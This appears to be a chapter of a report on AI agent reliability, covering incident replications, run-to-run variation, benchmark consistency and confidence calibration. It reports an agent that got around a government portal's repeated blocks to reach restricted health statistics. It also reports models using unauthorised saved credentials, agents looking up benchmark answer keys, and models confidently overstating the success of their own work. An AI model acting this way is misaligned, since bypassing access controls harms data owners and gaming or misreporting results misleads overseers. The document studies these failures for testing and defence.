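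Differences between the incident replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models for only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. This suggests that an organization whose agent can reach a live database will gain more from moving the database out of reach than from switching to a rival model of the same generation. All five current models avoided 23 hazards that older and weaker models did not, so models do still seem to be improving.

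Wang and colleagues also found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm (86%) had no attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. Software that looks for planted instructions would find nothing in the other 70. Accidents were also common, though less so, in the registry that Kumar and colleagues built. It has 81 records that involve both a generative agent that acted and real harm, and 34 of these (42%) had no attacker. Different rules for inclusion probably explain much of the gap. For example, Wang and colleagues exclude agents whose owners meant harm and count reported attack campaigns separately.

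### The Australian Medicare portal

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal OpenAI test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June and reports Albanese's account that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

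OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. It noticed the activity in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for disclosures. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had failed to detect the breach. For 12 weeks, therefore, the incident could not have appeared in any public collection, and it might never have appeared if OpenAI had not reviewed its models' activity after the Hugging Face break-in.

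Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident with a browser that held a saved sign-in for the restricted area of a statistics portal. The five models used the sign-in to enter that area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. In a longer series, GPT-5.6-luna entered it in 21 of 30 sessions, and again in none of the controls.

This is good evidence that current models will use access they find even when nobody gave it to them for the task, much as the PocketOS agent did with its token. It is much weaker evidence about what happened on 18 June, because an agent that gets around repeated refusals may have used something other than a saved sign-in. The Australian government's forensic investigation had also only just begun when these reports appeared.

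### Which change would have stopped the agent

A matched control can show that a shared database led to the loss, but not why the agent chose to run the command. To study that choice, Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm and cut each one off just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times with nothing changed. Then they made one edit at a time and had the model choose another five times. The edits included:

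- removing the part of the task that asked for the step, or the pressure to take it
- stating the hazard in the output of a tool
- repeating the user's rule in the user's own message
- removing text that a third party had written

As a kind of placebo, they also tried a neutral note of equal length that did not mention the hazard.

In 118 of the 208 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harmful choices by at least half, by a statistically clear margin, and the neutral note did not. In 63 sessions the task instructions included the harmful step, and in 53 the agent had never seen the hazard. Some sessions are in both groups because more than one edit would have helped.

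These results suggest different fixes. A developer can reword a task that asks for something dangerous, or show the agent a hazard it would otherwise miss (see the section on checking calls). Neither fix would have helped in another 42 sessions, where the model kept choosing the harmful step even when shown a warning. Of these, 37 involved models from Google and DeepSeek. In such cases, the protection has to come from outside the model, for example from a database login that cannot delete anything.

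Only 14 of the 208 sessions were rare slips, where the model usually chose differently when rerun. Most of the errors were repeatable, like that of the refund agent version that refunds the chair all 100 times. The sample somewhat overstates how common repeatable errors are, because sessions that ended in harm come disproportionately from situations where harm is likely. Still, running the agent again after a harmful call may produce the same call.

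### What a rebuilt incident leaves out

Wang and colleagues could not see the companies' logs, so they relied on published reports. Twelve replications did not reproduce the harm with any model. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, where the reports included the command but little of the conversation that led to it.

Tests modelled on two of the accidents in the previous section did not reproduce them. Two models faced a replication of the "terraform destroy" accident with an old state file, and neither destroyed anything in three sessions each. GPT-5.6-luna deleted no emails in 30 sessions that imitated Yue's inbox and the loss of her instruction through compaction. Thirty sessions without a deletion are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11% in that test. They are even weaker evidence about the real accidents, which involved other harnesses and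 much longer histories. Grigorev's and Yue's explanations remain plausible but unconfirmed.

The environments are also simpler than real products. To see whether this affected the results, Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 for the same models in the researchers' own harness. The similar results are reassuring for coding agents, but the check did not cover browsers, payments or email.

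Another reason for doubt is that language models built the replications. To test how much this mattered, a second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident would repeat in only 6 of the 11 cases. The totals across many replications are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

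An organization investigating its own accident can avoid much of this guesswork if it has kept the right records. Public reports rarely include the model's version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the harness, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful call. An investigator who has these can restore the session to the moment before the call, change one thing and run it again.

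## Measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies

Investigators rerun sessions to explain an accident, and testers can do the same before one happens. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency, gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. Someone who tried the request only once would have no reason to suspect that the agent's decision varies.

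### Running the same task many times

To repeat a test, the tester needs a copy of the tools that can be reset. Otherwise, changes from the first run, such as a refunded order, will affect the second. Each run starts with the same data and the same request. After each run, ordinary code compares the final state of the database with the state a correct agent would have produced. τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk that Rabanser and colleagues used, scores agents this way.

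The agent's closing message is a poor measure of how much its behaviour varies. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. The closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same.

The tool calls varied less. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. When a model used tools in a steady order on a task, it got the task right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the order varied more. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

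That conclusion would be dangerous for the online shop, because a refund for the lamp and a refund for the chair use the same tools in the same order and differ only in their arguments. In Yagubyan's tasks, the arguments that varied were mostly search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. A tester at the shop should require an exact match on the order number and the amount, and ignore differences in the "reason" field. The six models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the averages may not describe current models.

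### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three measures then describe its record on that task:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts
- pass^k = p^k, the probability of success in all k attempts
- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail

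The tester works out each measure per task and then averages over the tasks.

pass@k suits work where a failed attempt costs nothing and someone can recognise a success, such as a programmer who keeps the first version of a function that passes its tests. A refund agent has to be judged by pass^k. Eight customers with the same complaint get one attempt each, and every wrong attempt moves money.

Two hypothetical refund agents, each tested repeatedly on 100 tasks, illustrate the difference. Both succeed on 90% of attempts, but the first always passes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, while the second passes each task 90% of the time.

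| | First agent (same ten tasks always fail) | Second agent (any task can fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | more than 0.999 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A benchmark that runs each task once would give these agents the same score. The shop could make the first agent safe by finding the ten tasks and sending such requests to a clerk. This wouldn't work for the second agent, because each of the 100 tasks will eventually go wrong.

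Consistency alone doesn't measure quality, since an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1.00. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of test results for 15 agents, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14.

In practice nobody knows p, and a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

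pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If approval was the right answer, the airline agent succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs make ten pairs, and in three of those pairs both runs succeeded, so the agent's pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high.

Using few runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. On average, the score measured from n runs exceeds the true score by 4p(1 − p)/n. With five runs, an agent that decides by coin toss scores about 0.20 on average, although its true consistency is 0, and the second refund agent scores about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between agents that had the same number of runs.

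### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause is sampling, the random choice of each token described in the first section. If a model gives the lamp's order number a probability of 90% and the chair's 10%, about one run in ten will refund the chair. A developer can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, where the interface allows it, or by fixing the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the sampling, so the probabilities can still change between runs.

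The results change because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

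This explains how results could differ, but not why the order of additions would change between runs. The lab, an AI company, shows that the popular explanation is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, a graphics chip splits the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

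Responses to the same request vary because the number of requests from the server's other customers varies. To save time, a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software divides up its sums. The calculations for the same request are therefore rounded slightly differently on a busy server than on a quiet one. These differences usually change nothing, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. The text then continues from a different word, and an agent may make a different tool call.

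To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the parts of the software whose sums depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the server slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, which also lets the user fix a seed for each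 request. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a project that enforces identical results only for the requests that need them, so the rest run at nearly full speed.

These remedies help an organization that runs its own model, but a customer of a hosted model cannot control the batches. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model repeated its output exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

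*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of zero. A developer who compares two prompts by running each once could easily mistake this noise for an improvement.

### Different wording, different outcome

Customers rarely send identical requests, so a test should include the ways people actually write. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five versions of each task in their study that kept the meaning but had typos, abbreviations and missing words. One neatly phrased question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". They then divided the agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals.

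In the current tracker, this ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on open-ended research questions. The researchers suggest that misreading a request does less damage when only a few tool calls are possible. An agent that searches the web can start from a wrong interpretation and base every later step on it.

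Vague requests cause even more variation. Yagubyan included four deliberately unclear tasks, such as a request for help preparing for the next day's meetings. The consistency of the arguments was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others, a bigger difference than the choice of model made. Four tasks are weak evidence, but the result fits the advice to let customers pick an order from a menu.

### Reproducible output can still be wrong

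Software that always gives identical results for the same request would only make the refund agent repeat its mistake, as a low temperature would. The agent could still behave differently if the request changed by a single comma.

On a fully reproducible system, repeating a task gives the same result every time, so 100 successes are no more evidence of reliability than one. The tester has to vary the requests instead. Reproducibility mainly helps with debugging, because a developer can replay a failure exactly and check whether a change has fixed it.

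Variation can also be useful. A brainstorming tool should return different ideas each time, and when an agent's attempts differ, comparing several of them can sometimes improve its results, as the section on checking calls explains.

### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest measurements of this kind come from the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, published in its final form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks:

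- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest six or more.
- **τ-bench** is the simulated customer-service desk, in this case an airline's. The researchers used only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. Further runs used the rewritten instructions or data in a different format, for example with fields renamed and 14:00 written as 2:00 PM. In another set of runs, the software made tool calls fail at random with timeouts and server errors.

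Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models. In the tracker, scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.55 if every task ended the same way in about 87% of its runs, and 0.87 if the figure were about 97%. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The amount of computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA, so their cost is hard to budget.

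Most agents scored close to 1 on failed tool calls and changed data formats. The score for failed calls is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents may have faced few errors. The software was set to disturb 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode it then tried up to three times to recover, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the test ran as written, only about 10% of the disturbed calls, or roughly 2% of all calls, ended in an error that the agent could see.

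The final paper corrects a mistake in the preprint of February 2026, which many articles still quote. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all agree. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as a coin toss, whereas the corrected formula gives it 0.36.

The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. One file accessible to agents contained the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. They fixed all three leaks. Anyone who builds a private test should check for the same leaks, since an agent that can find the answer key will appear accurate and consistent.

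The study used only two sets of tasks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and one harness for each. Because τ-bench accuracy was measured on 26 tasks, an agent's score changes by almost four percentage points if it goes from always passing one task to always failing it. The study set the temperature to zero where it could, and agents that run at higher temperatures may well be less consistent than these scores suggest.

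### Errors that build up over long tasks

If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, as in the first section's example, its chance of finishing without an error falls from 61% over 50 steps to 0.99^100, or 37%, over 100. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. An agent that handles 99 of every 100 sessions perfectly, but gets every step wrong in the other one because it misunderstood the request, also has an average success rate per step of 0.99, yet it completes 99% of its sessions. Long tasks therefore fail less often than the formula predicts when failures cluster in a few hard cases, and also when the agent notices and repairs its errors. The formula overestimates success if the 0.99 comes from short tasks and later steps are harder, for instance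 because an early instruction has dropped out of the context window.

Time horizons give some idea of which effect is stronger. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on the tasks METR used then, this 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. To raise the model's success rate from 50% to 80%, someone would have to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

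If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured value is much lower, so the model failed at some short tasks and managed some very long ones. Task length alone is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can be trusted with. The estimate is rough, since METR's margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

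The Princeton results are also mixed. Accuracy fell on GAIA's harder questions, which take more steps, but consistency rose for some models and fell for others. A weak model can become more consistent on hard tasks because it fails them every time. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench covers sessions that last for hours or days, and Princeton University's submission lists how errors build up over such sessions among the questions that still need research. An early warning came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile or professed love for its users in long conversations. Microsoft then limited their length.

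### How little a clean test proves

An agent that passes every test run may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs don't rule out with 95% confidence. This rate is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30.

| Clean runs | Failure rate not ruled out | Wrong refunds a day, out of 1,000 |
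|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450 |
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The shop's agent, which gets 2% of its refunds wrong, would still have a 13% chance of passing a test of 100 runs without an error. For the 30 clean sessions with the imitation of Summer Yue's inbox, the rule gives 10%. The 11% quoted earlier comes from a slightly more cautious calculation.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet in use. Repeating one task 100 times shows only how the agent handles that task. The first refund agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks. A tester who picks 20 tasks at random and runs each five times has about a 12% chance of missing all the bad ones. If the tester instead picks 100 different tasks at random and runs each once, the chance of seeing no failure is less than one in 30,000. Many different tasks therefore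 give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than many repeats. Repeats show whether a failure is fixed or random, and five or ten runs of each important task will often be enough for that.

Even a large and varied test doesn't measure how an agent behaves in conditions the test leaves out, as Yue found when her agent moved from a small inbox to a large one.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

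One could object that measuring variation will soon be unnecessary. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so perhaps developers should concentrate on making models more capable and expect them to become more reliable as a result.

The mathematics partly supports this. If an agent's average success rate a is at least one half, its consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². The second refund agent's consistency of 0.64 is the lowest possible at 90% accuracy. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so the agent must be almost fully consistent.

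The tracker also offers some support. Its six most accurate agents have the six highest overall reliability scores. This is partly because the reliability score includes a measure of confidence that tends to favour more accurate agents. But the four agents with an accuracy above 74% also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, which don't depend on confidence.

Other results from the same source suggest otherwise. The fifth and sixth most accurate agents, which succeed 71% and 67% of the time, score 0.71 and 0.69 for outcome consistency. Two agents that succeed only 28% of the time score 0.70 and 0.69. Princeton University also reports that on GAIA two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors, even though accuracy had risen. The study includes nothing released after May 2026, so it can't show whether the same is true of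 later models.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a companion essay, *New Paper*, that they could be wrong. They calculate that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its unpredictability stops mattering. For the shop, that would mean between one wrong refund a day and one every 100 days.

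There is little evidence yet for either the straight line or the slower path. The objection that better models will eventually be more consistent is probably right, but the best agent in the tracker succeeds on only 80% of its tasks, and at that level two agents with the same accuracy can still behave very differently. An organization that wants to deploy an agent today has to measure how much that agent's behaviour varies. To show that the agent is 99.9% reliable, it will need about 3,000 varied test runs without a failure.

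## Testing whether the agent knows when it is wrong

Few agents would get through 3,000 varied test runs without a failure. An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if its confidence scores identify the doubtful cases in advance. If the refund agent gave low scores to its 20 wrong refunds a day and high scores to the other 980, the shop could hold back the 20 and let the rest through. An agent's failure rate doesn't show whether its scores separate wrong actions from right ones, so a tester has to measure that as well.

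### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The harness adds a confidence field to the tool's schema or sends a follow-up question, and the model writes a number such as 95%. This works with any model, but the number is generated like any other text and need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

If the interface shows the model's token probabilities, a developer can read them directly. The order numbers of the lamp (58231) and the chair (58213) start with the same three digits, so any doubt between the two orders would show up in the probabilities of the last two digits. Averaging over the whole call would hide that doubt, because the call also contains dozens of brackets and field names that the model is nearly certain about.

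Later training can also distort the probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its success rates after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs.

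A developer can also have the model answer several times, without executing anything, and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs choose the lamp, the score is 90%. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* justifies this method on the grounds that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question tends to give contradictory answers.

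Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and gave no final answer if it judged the two inconsistent. According to the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats, so the version of the refund agent that picks the chair all 100 times would get a perfect score for agreement.

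### Calibration and discrimination

Three measures are commonly used to score confidence. Each needs the stated confidence c and the outcome y for every attempt, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. The tester sorts the attempts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. Zero is perfect.
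- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random numbers score about 0.5.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (c − y)². It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

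Three hypothetical refund agents show why one measure isn't enough. Each gets 80 of 100 refunds right. The first reports 80% confidence every time. The second reports 95% on 80 requests and gets 76 of them right, then reports 20% on the other 20 and gets four right. The third reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (always 80%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
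| Second agent (95% or 20%) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Third agent (99% or 98%) | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use its scores to decide which refunds to stop, and no adjustment of the scores could separate the good refunds from the bad ones. The third agent's scores are badly inflated, but a developer who has seen enough test results could stop every error by rejecting anything below 99%. Developers can therefore often correct poor calibration afterward.

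### How confident is confident enough?

Suppose a right action gains b, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing costs nothing. If the action is right with probability p, the average gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when

p > L / (L + b)

Suppose a correct refund by the agent saves the shop $5 of a clerk's time, and a wrong one costs $200 in lost money and repairs. The agent should then act only when p is above 200/205, or about 0.976. At its actual success rate of 98%, it saves the shop an average of 90 cents per refund, but at 97% it would lose the shop an average of $1.15.

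The rule fails if the agent is overconfident. An agent that always reports 0.98 confidence will always pass the threshold. If it is right only 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 × $5 and loses 0.2 × $200 per refund on average, a net loss of $36.

Even good discrimination may not be enough. The second hypothetical agent never reaches the threshold, which is correct because the refunds it rates at 95% would lose the shop $5.25 each. The third agent would pass the threshold on every request and lose the shop $36 per refund until someone corrected its scores.

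High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that refunds rated at 0.98 succeed more than 97.6% of the time, the shop would need 122 of them in a row without an error. If the agent could lose a $1 million database for the same $5 gain, the threshold would be 0.999995, and the test would need about 600,000 runs in a row without an error. For actions like that, no confidence score is enough reason to let the agent proceed.

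### Predicted and actual success at programming

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate whether a coding agent built on the same model would succeed. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming jobs that typically require changes to several files. The researchers collected estimates at three stages:

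- **Before the work**, the model could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything.
- **During the work**, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- **After the work**, it reviewed the finished patch (the agent's changes to the code).

In a variant of the last stage, the instructions told the model to look for bugs before it gave an estimate.

| | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
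|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated the chance that their finished work was correct, and their estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

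Gemini 3 Pro was even more optimistic before the work, with an average estimate of 99%. But for all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did afterwards. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, a plausible-looking patch may distract the model from the difficulty of the task. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. On review, it gave the patch 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

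The agents' estimated chance of success fell as they worked, on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. It fell by about as much on tasks that eventually succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate. A developer who stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many tasks that were going to succeed, as well as those that were going to fail.

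Nor does a preference for its own output explain a model's optimism. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT gave higher estimates to its own patches than to Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's patches to its own. Estimates were too high in every combination. (The section on checking calls covers what agreement between models is worth.)

Gemini succeeded only 22 times in the study, so its AUROC figures are rough. The tasks were also hard, and the gap between reported confidence and success rate may be quite different on easier ones. For example, an agent that always reports 75% confidence is overconfident by 53 points if it succeeds 22% of the time, but the gap disappears if its success rate rises to 75%.

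### A lower average or a better signal

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of a patch's chance of success by 12 to 15 percentage points and improved calibration in all three. Sometimes they found a real problem. In an ordinary review, a model gave a one-line patch for a library website an 85% chance of success. A model told to look for bugs noticed that later code would leave out the new field and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

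When most attempts fail, however, any instruction that lowers a model's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the model finds no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the instruction lowered its estimates without making them better at separating good patches from bad. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two models probably did get better at spotting failures, but there were too few tasks to rule out chance.

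Recalibration is an easier way to lower the ECE. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past results and uses it to convert each stated confidence into the usual success rate at that confidence. For GPT, this reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would probably produce a larger error.

Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. GPT's AUROC is 0.58, so most of its corrected scores would lie close to 35%, and few if any would come near a threshold like 0.976. This is still better than false confidence, because the agent would stop acting on guesses. The developer has to refit the curve when the model or the mix of tasks changes.

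### How tools affect confidence

An agent's tools can also change how confident it is in its mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a model without tools, the same model with a tool, and a version trained to use the tool. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that all three got wrong.

Confidence in wrong answers rose when the agent had a search tool. On one set of factual questions, the average rose from 0.88 without search to 0.90 with it, and to 0.95 after training. On another set it rose from 0.86 to 0.97. Search also raised accuracy, from 15.5% to 43.1% on the first set, but it made the remaining errors harder to recognise from the stated confidence.

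With a tool that runs code, confidence in wrong answers fell on all three sets of mathematics problems, from 0.97 to 0.87 on one of them. The researchers' explanation is that running code gives definite feedback, such as an error message, whereas search returns noisy text that can appear to support a wrong answer.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the models that companies use for agents. The researchers also tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference between the tools may come partly from the kind of question. Even with the code tool, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was between 0.87 and 0.89.

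The refund agent's look-up tool could have a similar effect to search. It returned two real orders, which gave the model a valid order number to copy but did not show which item was broken.

### Better calibration in newer models

The Princeton study's results are more favourable to recent models. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration improved, as mentioned in the first section, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and the open-ended research questions of GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

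In Princeton University's tracker, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. At 0.75, the best agent gives a randomly chosen success a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure about three times in four. That is useful for deciding which results to check first, but far from good enough to let the agent act alone whenever its confidence is high.

Some of the improvement in calibration probably comes from higher accuracy alone. The tracker's calibration score is 1 minus the ECE, so an agent that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of its tasks and has a calibration score of 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.54, so its stated confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. Other agents are better calibrated than their accuracy alone would explain. The best-calibrated one scores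 0.93 with an accuracy of 74.6%.

This also helps reconcile the Princeton results with those of Kaddour and colleagues, because models that tend to report high confidence will look much better on tasks they usually complete than on hard programming tasks.

Mistakes in the test can also distort the result. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved more noticeably than most other measures, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. A tester who finds a confident failure should check the answer key before concluding that the agent was wrong.

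### Why training can reward guessing

In their two papers, Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of confident errors. The first of its two parts concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. This explains an invented birthday better than it explains the refund for the chair, since the shop's database had just supplied the right order number.

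The second part applies more directly to agents. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a patch passes its tests. An agent that stops and reports that it can't solve the problem gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

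Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so the incentive can influence what they release. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini, but Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, a model should answer only if it is more than L/(1 + L) likely to be right. This is the refund agent's rule with b = 1. When the researchers tried this on four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9 points, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. The shop's losses correspond to a penalty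 of 40 points, so writing the stakes into the agent's instructions is unlikely to be enough.

Other researchers dispute how much of the problem this explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate their effects by experiment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds another cause, which is that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a model can score higher by sounding sure.

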